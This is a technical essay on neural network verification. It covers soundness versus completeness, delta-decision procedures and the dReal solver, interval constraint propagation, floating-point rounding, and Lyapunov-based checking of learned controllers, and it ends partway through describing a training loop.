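# One-sided soundness in approximate decision procedures and the guarantees about neural networks that survive it

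## Which errors a verifier may make, and which it may not

Neural network verification uses a program, called a verifier, to prove that a network has a stated property on every input in a stated region. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while a verifier covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region at once. Its verdict can therefore provide a stronger guarantee than any number of tests, provided the verdict is right.

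Most verifiers approximate, which introduces errors. An approximate decision procedure is a program that answers a yes-or-no question while allowing some numerical error. It is one-sidedly sound when one of its two answers is always correct and the other may be wrong within a stated tolerance. Verifiers need one-sided soundness, so they must never report that a property holds when it doesn't. They may fail to prove a property that is true, and users can tolerate some of these failures.

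### A property and its negation

A feed-forward neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed activation function to the results. Verification research deals mostly with networks that use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

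*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives a small example network with two inputs and three ReLUs. With one choice of weights, it computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is exactly the larger of the two inputs. With another choice, which includes numbers like 0.33 and 1.13, its outputs only come close to the maximum: 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. A verifier answers questions such as how far the second network strays from the maximum on other inputs, which three evaluations, or even three million, would not settle.

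A verifier can check a property only if someone states it mathematically. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a dog", and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. It is easier to formalize the requirement that a loan decision ignores gender, or that a small network always picks the same class as the large one it replaces. The standard property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's classification of it.

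Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, set it up as follows. Take an input x*, such as a photograph, and a small number ε. The region D contains every input x whose distance from x* is at most ε. If distance means the largest change to any single coordinate, D is a box in which each pixel may move up or down by ε independently of the rest. The classifier has one output per class and chooses the class with the largest output. It is robust at x* if every x in D receives the same class as x*. Now add one more layer, which subtracts each class's output from the output for the class of x*, and call the extended network f. If "stop sign" scores 4.1 and "speed limit" scores 3.8, the corresponding output of f is 0.3, and the label survives as long as no such difference drops below zero. Local robustness then takes the form that most of the field works with:

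for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0,

where the inequality applies to each output of f. The negation is that some x in D has f(x) < 0 in at least one output. Such an x is a counterexample.

Many verifiers give the negation of the property to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a formula true. The formula describes the region D, every weighted sum and every ReLU in the network, and the condition f(x) < 0. If the solver finds suitable values, the x among them is a counterexample. If it returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, no such values exist, so every input in D has f(x) ≥ 0 and the property holds. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, treat the same question as a reachability problem, which asks whether any input that meets one specification can lead to an output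 that meets another. When the second specification describes bad outputs, the network is safe if the answer is no.

### Sound, complete, and the four cases

A verifier may return "proved", "violated" or "unknown" for a property. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time.

| | The property is true | The property is false |
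|---|---|---|
| **"Proved"** | Correct certificate | False certificate: a counterexample exists |
| **"Violated" or "unknown"** | False alarm | Justified refusal |

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved (the top right cell stays empty) and complete if it never fails to prove a true one (the bottom left cell stays empty). Either is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always prints "unknown" is sound, and one that always prints "proved" is complete. Szász and colleagues give a more realistic example of a complete but unsound verifier, a heuristic search for adversarial inputs that returns "true" whenever it finds none. It approves every true property, since there is no counterexample to find, but it also approves every false property whose counterexamples it misses.

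Of the two errors, a false certificate does far more harm to a safety claim. Such a claim has the form "no input in D leads to a bad output", so a single counterexample makes it false. Once a verifier issues a certificate, people stop looking for counterexamples, and they may drop tests, remove a fallback, or use the result as a premise in a larger argument about a car or an aircraft. Users cannot tell a false certificate from a correct one, so if they know that a verifier sometimes issues false ones, they can treat its certificates only as evidence of uncertain strength, not as proofs.

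A false alarm, by contrast, leaves the user roughly where they were before running the verifier. It is also often easy to detect, because a "violated" verdict normally comes with an input that anyone can run through the network to check. A certificate covers infinitely many inputs, so no single run can confirm it.

Researchers often summarise a network by its verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies as robust. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 test images meet both conditions. If the verifier is sound, the network is correct and robust on at least 600 images, no matter how many of the other 400 are false alarms. If an unknown number of the certificates are false, the true number could be higher or lower than 600.

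*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) goes further and argues that some false alarms are worth having. Its procedures raise an alarm when a slightly relaxed version of the formula, its delta-weakening, has a solution, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". That seems right for systems that close to being unsafe, but it does not justify the false alarms that a verifier with crude bounds raises about networks that are safe by a wide margin.

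False alarms still matter. A sound verifier is useless if it answers "unknown" on nearly every network anyone cares about. A spurious "violated" can be worse than "unknown", since engineers may retrain a network that had nothing wrong with it, perhaps making it less accurate. People who have seen a long run of false alarms also tend to ignore the next one or switch the tool off, so they lose the benefit of its soundness. A verifier must be sound, and among sound verifiers, the better one proves more of the true properties in the time available.

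The meanings of "sound" and "complete" vary between fields. For people who build bug-finders, a "sound" tool can be one whose every reported bug is real, and a "complete" one misses no bug. The words keep their logical meaning but apply to the statement "there is a bug" rather than a verifier's statement "there is none". If a tool has only two possible answers, the meanings swap exactly, so a verifier that issues no false certificates is a complete bug-finder. Usage also varies within neural network verification. Szász and colleagues note that other authors have used different terms. Sälzer and Lange observe that attacks and testing cannot guarantee the absence of errors, and say that formal verification ensures "completeness", although for a verifier the property that rules out missed errors is soundness. It is safer to ask which of a tool's answers one can rely on. Here, "sound" always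 refers to the answer "proved".

### Why exact answers are often out of reach

A sound, complete and fast verifier would make it unnecessary to choose between errors. Mathematical limits restrict how close a verifier can come to this, and how strict they are depends on which functions appear in the problem.

Once formulas may combine sine with ordinary arithmetic, no such verifier can exist, however slow. Gao and colleagues recall that satisfiability of these formulas over the real numbers is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer on every formula. This is because sine lets a formula define the whole numbers. The only zero of sine between 3 and 4 is π, so a formula can define π, and then sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number. If the variables may range over all the reals, a solver for such formulas could therefore decide whether any polynomial equation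 has whole-number solutions, and it was proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do that. Sine is rare as an activation function but common in the equations of motion for systems that swing or turn.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verification is decidable for networks with the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, together with ReLU and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Tarski's question whether that theory is decidable was still open when Bollig wrote in April 2026. One direction of the proof is routine, because all of these functions can be defined with exponentials. The other is less obvious and uses the fact that, for r between 0 and 1, ln r equals the inverse of sigmoid at r, minus twice the inverse of tanh at r, plus ln(1 + r), which the logarithmic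 ReLU supplies. Networks can therefore express logarithms, and hence exponentials. They can then express multiplication by adding the logarithms of two numbers and exponentiating the sum, which is enough to express the entire theory.

ReLU networks are easier to verify. A ReLU is either active, passing its input through unchanged, or inactive, with output zero. If we fix which ReLUs are active, the whole network becomes a linear function. Bollig uses the two cases to translate any ReLU network into linear real arithmetic, a logic of sums, constant multiples and comparisons for which decision procedures exist. A sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks is therefore possible in principle.

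The obstacle is time, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete and deciding that none exists is coNP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" does. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that the question was still open in late November 2026 and that most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

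Katz and colleagues presented the NP-completeness result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange accepted the claim but found flaws in both halves of its proof. To show that the problem is in NP, the original proof guessed a counterexample and checked it. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and the proof did not show that one with a short description exists. The repair is to guess which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. This leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

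The other half shows that verification is at least as hard as 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", comes out true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) equals 0 when all three values are 0 and equals 1 otherwise, so one ReLU can represent a clause. A network's inputs can be any real numbers, however, and an input of 0.4 is neither true nor false. The original proof included a small sub-network meant to exclude such values, and Sälzer and Lange showed that it let through everything between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes ReLU(r − ½) + ReLU(½ − r) − ½, which is zero at r = 0 and r = 1 and nowhere else. (Katz and colleagues repaired this part separately, in a slightly different way.)

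Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains hard even for networks with just one layer and a single output. It also remains hard for networks only four neurons wide, if they can be deep, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026). *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) established that the problem stays in NP with other piecewise linear activation functions, but these do not make it easy either. Under any fixed limit on the number of ReLUs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. But thirty ReLUs allow about a billion activation patterns, and useful networks have far more than thirty.

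These limits apply to the worst case, and good verifiers solve many practical problems after checking only a fraction of the patterns. NP-completeness alone also does not imply that the worst cases take exponential time, though people often assume it does. For satisfiability, that conclusion came from a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which computer scientists used to rely on. The hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) explained in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* after an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. The refutation does not help verifiers in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the proof's parameters that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

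The designer of a verifier therefore has to give up speed, completeness or soundness. A slow verifier may keep its user waiting, possibly forever. An incomplete one raises false alarms, typically because it computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. Only giving up soundness defeats the purpose of verification, but it can happen by accident because computers only approximate real numbers.

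### Rounding, in one sum

The theory above concerns the real-number network, which is the mathematical function computed exactly. Computers store most non-integer quantities as floating-point numbers of the form s · 2^e, where the significand s holds the digits and the exponent e sets the scale. The common 32-bit format has 23 bits for the significand, 8 for the exponent and 1 for the sign, and the 64-bit format has 52, 11 and 1. When a result does not fit, the computer rounds it to a neighbouring number that does.

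Szász and colleagues give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just above 2^24 = 16,777,216 are two apart, so 16,777,217 can't be represented. The usual rule rounds it down to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2^24 leaves 0. 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent 16,777,217 exactly, so the result is 1.

A verifier that used the 32-bit result would confirm that the sum is at most 0, which is false. The classic protection is outward rounding. The program computes two bounds, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up whenever a result cannot be represented exactly. Here 2^24 + 1 rounds down to 16,777,216, which gives a lower bound of 0 on the sum, and rounds up to 16,777,218, which gives an upper bound of 2. The interval from 0 to 2 contains the true value, 1, but is wider than necessary. A verifier that uses it therefore cannot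 prove the true statement that the sum is at least 1, and raises a false alarm.

The order of addition also matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when added from left to right, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 because the large numbers cancel first. The claim "the sum is at least 1" is therefore true of the exact sum but false of the first 32-bit sum. The same problem appears in 64-bit arithmetic at 2^53. A layer of a neural network consists of long sums, and the order in which a machine adds the terms depends on the software, the hardware and how the work is split between processors, so it can change from one run to the next. The deployed network, meaning the network as it actually runs, can therefore differ from the real-number network and can give different results on different runs.

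## Delta-decision procedures

No algorithm can exactly decide every formula that mixes sine with ordinary arithmetic. Gao and colleagues showed in 2012 that the problem becomes decidable if the variables range over bounded intervals and the solver is allowed a small numerical error in one of its two answers. Such a solver, called a delta-decision procedure, always stops, and its other answer is always exactly right. When a verifier uses the procedure to search for counterexamples, the exact answer is that none exists, which certifies the property.

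### Bounded formulas and the two answers

A bounded formula is a statement that some values of the variables x₁, …, xₙ, each from a given bounded interval, satisfy a combination of equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Its functions must be computable, meaning that a program can approximate their values to any desired accuracy, given accurate enough approximations of the inputs. All such functions are continuous. They include polynomials, exponentials, sine, the maximum of two numbers, and solutions of differential equations whose rate of change is given by a Lipschitz-continuous function. ReLU is a maximum, and sigmoid and tanh are built from exponentials, so bounded formulas can describe the usual neural networks on a box of inputs.

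Gao and colleagues first rewrite the formula using only equations. An inequality g ≥ 0 becomes g − v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges from 0 to some number above the maximum of g. For a positive rational number δ, the delta-weakening then replaces every equation f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ. Every solution of the original formula also solves the weakening, which may have additional solutions. The weakening is solvable exactly when shifting the equations by some constants between −δ and δ gives a solvable formula.

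The procedure returns one of two answers. "Unsat" means that the original formula has no solution. "Delta-sat" means that the delta-weakening has one. An algorithm is delta-complete if it returns a correct answer of this kind for every bounded formula. Sometimes both answers are correct, and then the algorithm may return either:

| Original formula | Delta-weakening | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
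| Has a solution | Has a solution | "Delta-sat" only |
| Has no solution | Has a solution | "Unsat" or "delta-sat" |
| Has no solution | Has no solution | "Unsat" only |

The formula "some x in [−1, 1] has x² + 0.001 = 0" is false because the left side is never below 0.001. With δ = 0.01, the weakened formula requires only that |x² + 0.001| ≤ 0.01, which x = 0 satisfies, so either answer is correct. With δ = 0.0005, the weakened formula has no solution, so the procedure must return "unsat".

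For local robustness, a counterexample is an x in D with f(x) < 0, while any x in D with f(x) < δ satisfies the weakened condition. A delta-complete solver must therefore certify the property if f is at least δ on all of D, and must return "delta-sat" if a counterexample exists. It may do either if the smallest value of f lies between 0 and δ.

This reading assumes the formula represents the network as a single function. Many encodings instead give each hidden value its own variable and equation. The weakening allows a slack of δ in each equation, and later layers can amplify it. For example, a slack of 0.001 in a hidden value with an outgoing weight of 50 shifts the next sum by 0.05. The extra slack can produce more false alarms, but it can't make an "unsat" wrong, because "unsat" refers to the original formula.

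### Why the relaxed problem is decidable

The proof gives a program that evaluates the formula on a grid. For a single equation f = 0 on a box, the program first calculates a distance so small that f changes by less than δ/4 between any two points closer together than that. It can always find such a distance when f is computable and the box is closed and bounded. It then lays a grid over the box so that every point of the box lies within that distance of a grid point. At each grid point, it computes f with an error below δ/8 and tests whether the absolute value of the result is less than δ/2.

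If some grid point passes the test, the true value of |f| there is less than δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8 < δ, so the point satisfies the weakening and "delta-sat" is correct.

If every grid point fails, |f| is at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8 at all of them. At any other point of the box, f differs from its value at a nearby grid point by less than δ/4. So |f| is greater than 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 on the entire box, which means the equation has no solution and "unsat" is correct, even though the program checked only finitely many points. With several equations, the program applies the same test to each and combines the results according to the formula's "and"s and "or"s.

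For x² + 0.001 = 0 and δ = 0.01, a grid spacing of 0.00125, which gives 1,601 points, is fine enough because the slope of x² on [−1, 1] is at most 2 in magnitude. At x = 0 the computed value is at most 0.001 + 0.00125 = 0.00225, which is below the threshold of 0.005, so the procedure returns "delta-sat". With δ = 0.001, the grid has 16,001 points and the threshold falls to 0.0005. Every computed value is at least 0.000875, so the procedure returns "unsat", although x = 0 still solves the weakening.

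The relaxation works because the procedure no longer has to distinguish zero from a very small number, which is impossible in general using approximations of finite precision. It only has to establish either that f is nowhere zero or that |f| is somewhere below δ. At least one of these always holds, and approximate values are enough to find one that does.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, extended the result to formulas with "for every" and "there is" in any order. They turn the formula into a single number by replacing "and" with a minimum, "or" with a maximum, "for every x in an interval" with a minimum over the interval, and "there is an x in an interval" with a maximum over it. The robustness claim "for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0" becomes the smallest value that f takes on D. A program approximates this number to within about δ/4 and compares the approximation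 with δ/2. If the approximation is at least δ/2, the claim is true. If it is smaller, the stronger claim "for every x in D, f(x) ≥ δ" is false.

The relaxed problem is also no harder than many that solvers already handle. It is NP-complete for formulas built from functions that programs can approximate in polynomial time, such as exponentials and sine, provided there is a limit on how deeply the formula nests them. Without that limit, evaluating a long composition can take exponential time. The problem is in NP because a single grid point, whose coordinates need only polynomially many digits, is enough to prove "delta-sat". Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete, so allowing an error of δ puts verification of networks with smooth activation functions, for which there may be no known exact algorithm, in the same class.

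With differential equations, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is larger than NP. The complexity increases because solving even one differential equation can be PSPACE-complete.

### Interval constraint propagation

The grid is too slow to use because, with 16,001 points per variable, three variables already need about four trillion evaluations. Practical solvers instead use interval constraint propagation, which discards large regions at once and examines closely only those that might contain a solution.

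The method relies on interval extensions. An interval extension of f takes a box and returns an interval that contains every value of f on that box. To build one, a program replaces each operation in f by its interval version: [a, b] + [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. The algorithm keeps a list of boxes, which at first holds only the full region, and repeats these steps:

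1. **Prune.** Take a box from the list and remove parts of it on which the interval extension of some equation excludes zero.
2. **Branch.** If a box remains and is still too large, split it in two and put both halves on the list.
3. **Stop.** If the remaining box is small enough, return "delta-sat". If the list is empty, return "unsat".

Gao and colleagues illustrate pruning with x − y² = 0, where x lies in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. On the half with y in [2, 4], the interval extension is [1, 2] − [4, 16] = [−15, −2]. This interval does not contain zero, so the algorithm cuts y down to [0, 2] in one step. It can then remove y in [0, 0.9], where the extension is [1, 2] − [0, 0.81] = [0.19, 2]. It can never remove the whole box, because the box contains solutions, such as x = 1 and y = 1. After enough splitting, the algorithm reaches a small box that it cannot rule out and returns "delta-sat".

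The false formula from before shows why branching helps. If a program evaluates x² as x · x, the interval product for x in [−1, 1] is [−1, 1], because interval multiplication allows the two factors to have opposite signs. Adding 0.001 leaves an interval that contains zero, so pruning removes nothing. After one split, both [−1, 0] and [0, 1] give [0.001, 1.001], which excludes zero, so the algorithm discards both halves and returns "unsat". The grid procedure returned "delta-sat" for this formula with δ = 0.01, so two delta-complete procedures can disagree on the same input without either being wrong.

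The value of δ determines how small a box must be before the algorithm stops. In the theoretical version, all its sides must be short enough that every function in the formula varies by less than δ across the box. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) gives a more practical rule, under which the algorithm stops when the interval extension of every equation is narrower than δ. Since pruning has left zero inside each of these intervals, every point of the box has |f| < δ and solves the weakening.

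Solvers differ in how they prune, and Gao and colleagues proved that the algorithm is delta-complete, for a suitable choice of box size, if and only if pruning meets three conditions:

- The pruned box lies inside the original box. Otherwise pruning could keep enlarging boxes and the algorithm might never stop.
- If the pruned box is not empty, the interval extension of f on it contains zero. Otherwise "delta-sat" could be wrong. For x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1], a faulty operator could prune the box to the single point x = 1, where the left side equals 2.
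- Every solution in the original box is also in the pruned box. Otherwise "unsat" could be wrong. An operator that pruned every box to nothing would "refute" every formula.

The third condition ensures that "unsat" answers are correct, and so are the certificates of a verifier that relies on them. If either of the other conditions fails, the user loses time or gets a false alarm. Computers store the endpoints of the intervals as floating-point numbers, so the third condition requires outward rounding. If a program rounds an endpoint inward, the interval may narrowly exclude zero, and the algorithm may discard the only counterexample.

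### The solver dReal

Gao, Kong and Clarke built the open-source solver dReal on this theory. It handles polynomials, trigonometric functions and exponentials, among others, and returns either "unsat" or "delta-sat" (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013, *dReal*). It combines numerical packages with an existing SMT solver, opensmt (Bae, Kong and Gao, 2015, *SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal*). A Boolean solver chooses which of the alternatives joined by "or" to pursue, and interval constraint propagation checks the resulting equations. If propagation refutes the equations for every choice, dReal returns "unsat".

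A problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. *SAT Modulo ODEs*, by Gao, Kong and Clarke, reports runs on benchmarks with several hundred nonlinear differential equations and variables. Yet dReal can fail on formulas with only about ten variables, as Gao and colleagues found when they ran it on 916 nonlinear formulas from Flyspeck, a project to verify by computer the proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. With δ = 0.001 and five minutes per formula, dReal returned "unsat" for 107, or 12 percent. The team had not tuned the solver for these formulas, which contain very many arithmetic operations and trigonometric functions.

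The same team found a failure of the kind the third pruning condition rules out. In a version of the standard C library included in Ubuntu 12.10, the sine function returned a value above 10^53 for −2.437592 when the processor was set to round upward, although the true value lies between −1 and 1. Any interval solver that called this function could lose solutions, even if its algorithm had been proved correct. This was one reason the team made dReal produce proofs that a separate program can check.

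In practice, there is also a third outcome. *Finding Photonics Circuits via δ-weakening SMT* (2025) treats dReal as returning "unknown" when it runs out of time or crashes. A delta-complete algorithm always terminates, but it may take longer than a user can wait.

### What the answers mean for safety

In bounded model checking, the solver checks a formula describing a run of the system that starts in a permitted state, follows the system's rules for n steps and ends in an unsafe state. An "unsat" result proves that the modelled system is safe for n steps. The tolerance δ does not weaken this conclusion, but it applies to the model in exact real arithmetic, such as a neural network computed with real numbers.

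"Delta-sat" is harder to interpret. If a counterexample exists, dReal cannot return "unsat", but the box it reports need only contain solutions of the weakening, and the real counterexample may be somewhere else. *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020) accordingly samples states from the reported box and treats them as points where the inequality fails or comes close to failing. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) notes that dReal may return spurious counterexamples, but its statement that dReal always finds a counterexample if one exists is slightly too strong.

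For a neural network, a sampled input with a clearly negative f(x) confirms the alarm. If f(x) isn't negative, the alarm may still be real, because another point may be a counterexample. Solving the formula again with a smaller δ may show whether one exists.

### Should a fragile system count as safe?

Gao and colleagues defend a false "delta-sat" by arguing that a system so close to being unsafe should not count as safe. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, 2013) gives a similar motivation: engineers look for designs that tolerate small disturbances because manufacturing is imprecise and environments are unpredictable. The argument is convincing when δ stands for the error of a sensor or the uncertainty in a coefficient of friction.

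But δ perturbs the formula, and a perturbed formula might not describe anything that could happen to the system. Multiplying an equation f = 0 by 1,000 changes nothing about the system, yet a δ of 0.01 then allows f to deviate from zero by only 0.00001. Franek and colleagues also point out that "some x in [0, 2] has x − 1 = 0" stays true under small perturbations, but can become false if the formula states the equation twice, joined by "and", because the two copies can shift in different directions. A user therefore has to work out what a slack of δ means in each equation before concluding from "delta-sat" that a system is fragile.

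Some true properties have no margin even though they do not seem fragile. For example, a network that ends in a ReLU never produces a negative output. The weakened negation of this property says that some output is below δ, which is true wherever the output is zero, so a delta-complete solver may answer "delta-sat" however small δ is. The problem is worse for equalities. One of the example networks in Bollig's lecture notes computes exactly the larger of its two inputs, and the negation of that property has the form f ≠ 0. Brauße, Korovin and colleagues (2021) observe in *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* that the weakening of such a formula is true whatever f is, so delta-completeness never requires a solver to prove an exact equality.

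The argument also implies that a verifier should not certify a fragile system. A delta-complete solver may still do so, because it can return "unsat" whenever both answers are correct. An "unsat" answer is exact, but it does not guarantee that the formula stays unsatisfiable under small perturbations. For example, interval constraint propagation refuted x² + 0.001 = 0 above with δ = 0.01, even though subtracting 0.001 from the left side creates a solution.

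Users who want a margin have to include it in the property they check. If the solver refutes "some x in D has f(x) < 0.01", then f is at least 0.01 on all of D. *Descriptive Control Theory* (Gao, 2014) recommends this approach for properties such as stability, because the strengthened problem is the one engineers really want to solve. The user chooses which quantity needs a margin and how large it should be. That seems a better way to deal with fragility than relying on δ to detect it. A "delta-sat" answer is a good reason to investigate a system, but it doesn't prove that the system violates the property.

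### Limits

The variables must be bounded. This restriction matters little for local robustness, where D is a small box, but it excludes questions about unlimited time or distance. Gao and colleagues show that it is necessary when formulas may contain arbitrary computable functions. For any computer program, there is a computable number a that is positive if the program halts and zero if it never does. The equation a·x = 1 then has a solution exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. If x can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny positive a gives a solution, and allowing a small error in the equation does not help. If x is bounded, a sufficiently small a keeps a·x close to zero for every allowed x, and the solver need not distinguish a from zero.

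No general test can determine whether a formula lies in the zone where both answers are correct. Any formula in that zone is false by definition. A formula outside it is either true or has a false weakening, so a delta-decision procedure correctly determines whether it is true. An algorithm that could recognise the zone would therefore let us decide every formula exactly, which is impossible for formulas with sine.

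The amount of computation is the main obstacle in practice. Interval constraint propagation may have to split every variable, and a network that takes 28 by 28 pixel images as input has 784 input variables. Halving each pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes. Pruning avoids most of these splits when the interval extensions are tight, but the extensions tend to be loose for large networks.

A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer but can slow the solver down exponentially. Gao and colleagues suggest that users choose δ according to the errors the system should tolerate. Theorem proving can't tolerate any, since a theorem that is almost true is false, so there they recommend starting with any δ and reducing it after each "delta-sat". If f stays above some positive number on D, this eventually yields "unsat". If the smallest value of f is zero, or if a real counterexample exists, the loop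 may go on forever.

### Other ways to relax the question

Delta-decisions belong to a longer line of work that uses robustness to get around undecidability. *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* showed that, for several kinds of system, reachability is decidable if infinitesimal perturbations do not change which states the system can reach. Later approaches differ in what an algorithm may do when a problem is not robust.

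Franek and colleagues' quasi-decision procedure never returns a wrong answer, but it may run forever. It always stops if the formula is robust, meaning that small continuous perturbations would leave its truth value unchanged. "Some x in [−1, 1] has sin x = 0" is robust because the sine curve still crosses zero after a small shift. "Some x in [1, 2] has sin x = 1" is true but not robust, because the curve only touches 1 at its peak.

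Unlike a delta-decision procedure, this method can prove that an equation has a solution. A "delta-sat" answer does not establish even that x = 0 has a solution in [−10, 10]. For a continuous function of one variable, a change of sign is enough to prove that a solution exists, and a tool from topology called the degree extends the idea to several variables. The method applies only to formulas in which no block of equations contains more variables than equations. Proving that equations have solutions matters less in the search for counterexamples, since the condition there is usually an inequality, f(x) < 0, and evaluating the network at one suitable point confirms it.

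"Delta-sat" asserts only that some perturbation makes the equations solvable, while a stricter notion requires them to stay solvable under every perturbation up to a given size. The equation x² = 0 has a solution, but x² + 0.001 = 0 does not, so x² = 0 fails the stricter test for any size of 0.001 or more. *Robust Satisfiability of Systems of Equations* (Franek and Krčál, 2014) shows that, for n equations between piecewise linear functions, the stricter problem is decidable if n is even or at most 2, or if the domain has at most 2n − 3 dimensions. For odd n above 2 and domains of 2n − 2 dimensions, no algorithm can always pick a true statement from "the tolerated perturbation is greater than 0" and "it is less than 1". Asking only about some perturbation gives a weaker guarantee but keeps the problem decidable in every dimension.

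ksmt, the calculus that Brauße and colleagues analyse, starts from exact answers and adds the tolerance afterwards. It separates a formula into linear constraints and nonlinear ones, and looks for rational values that satisfy the linear part. If these values violate a nonlinear constraint, it adds a new linear constraint that excludes them but excludes no solution of the original formula. Its answers "sat" and "unsat" are both exact, and it uses exact real arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. The drawback is that it may go on adding constraints forever.

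The extended version, delta-ksmt, may also return "delta-sat" when its current values satisfy the linear constraints exactly and the nonlinear ones to within δ. Otherwise it excludes a ball around those values. If the radius of these balls never falls below some fixed positive size, the search of a bounded region ends after finitely many exclusions. The algorithm chooses each radius based on how many digits of the input the program for f had to read. If k digits were enough to show that the constraint fails, it also fails at every input that agrees to that precision. A radius chosen this way usually excludes a larger region than one based on a single worst-case bound for the whole domain.

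Delta-ksmt keeps linear constraints exact, which suits neural networks because the weighted sums in each layer are linear. With tanh as the activation function, only the activation constraints are relaxed by δ. With ReLU, each activation consists of two linear cases, so none of the network's constraints need relaxing.

*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) presents delta-complete procedures for formulas that begin with "there is" and continue with "for every". Design problems often take this form, as when an engineer needs controller settings that make every state in a region behave well. The procedures propose settings, search for a state where they fail, and use each such counterexample to prune the remaining settings. Numerical optimization strengthens the counterexamples.

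## Delta-decisions applied to learned controllers

A controller reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action, such as the torque on a joint. For a pendulum, the state x consists of an angle and an angular velocity. The controller and the laws of motion together determine the state's rate of change, dx/dt = f(x). Engineers usually want the system to settle at an equilibrium, a state where f(x) = 0, and choose coordinates that put it at the origin. When the laws of motion contain sine and the controller is a neural network with tanh activations, delta-decision procedures are well suited to questions about f.

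Stability is hard to verify directly. Gao wrote it as a logical formula: for every distance ε there is a distance r such that every trajectory starting within r of the origin stays within ε of it at all later times. Because the formula alternates between "for every" and "there is" and refers to solutions of a differential equation, delta-decisions for such formulas are PSPACE-complete in general. Control theory provides a simpler method, in which a verifier is given a suitable function of the state and only has to check a condition at each state, without following trajectories.

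### What the two certificates prove

A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy. On a region D around the origin, it must satisfy three conditions:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in D.
- V̇(x) < 0 at every other state in D, where V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x.

If the origin is an equilibrium and these conditions hold, it is asymptotically stable, meaning trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. For the system dx/dt = −x, the function V(x) = x² works, since V̇(x) = 2x · (−x) = −2x².

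Under these conditions, any set {V ≤ c} that lies entirely inside D is a region of attraction. Every trajectory that starts in such a set converges to the origin and never leaves the set, because V would have to rise for it to leave. The conditions don't guarantee convergence from every starting point in D, because a trajectory can leave D while V is still falling.

A barrier certificate instead proves safety, using a function B that is at least zero on every permitted starting state, negative on every unsafe state, and increasing along trajectories wherever B(x) = 0. To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to cross B = 0 downwards, which the last condition rules out. Trajectories that start where B ≥ 0 therefore stay there indefinitely, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes. The system need not settle anywhere; a robot,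 for example, could circle a room forever without hitting a wall.

### The learn-and-check loop

Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is hard, so Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a neural network to be one and used dReal to check it. Their method repeats three steps:

1. **Train.** Starting from 500 or 1,000 random states, gradient descent adjusts V and the controller together. It reduces the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) over the states, plus V(0)².
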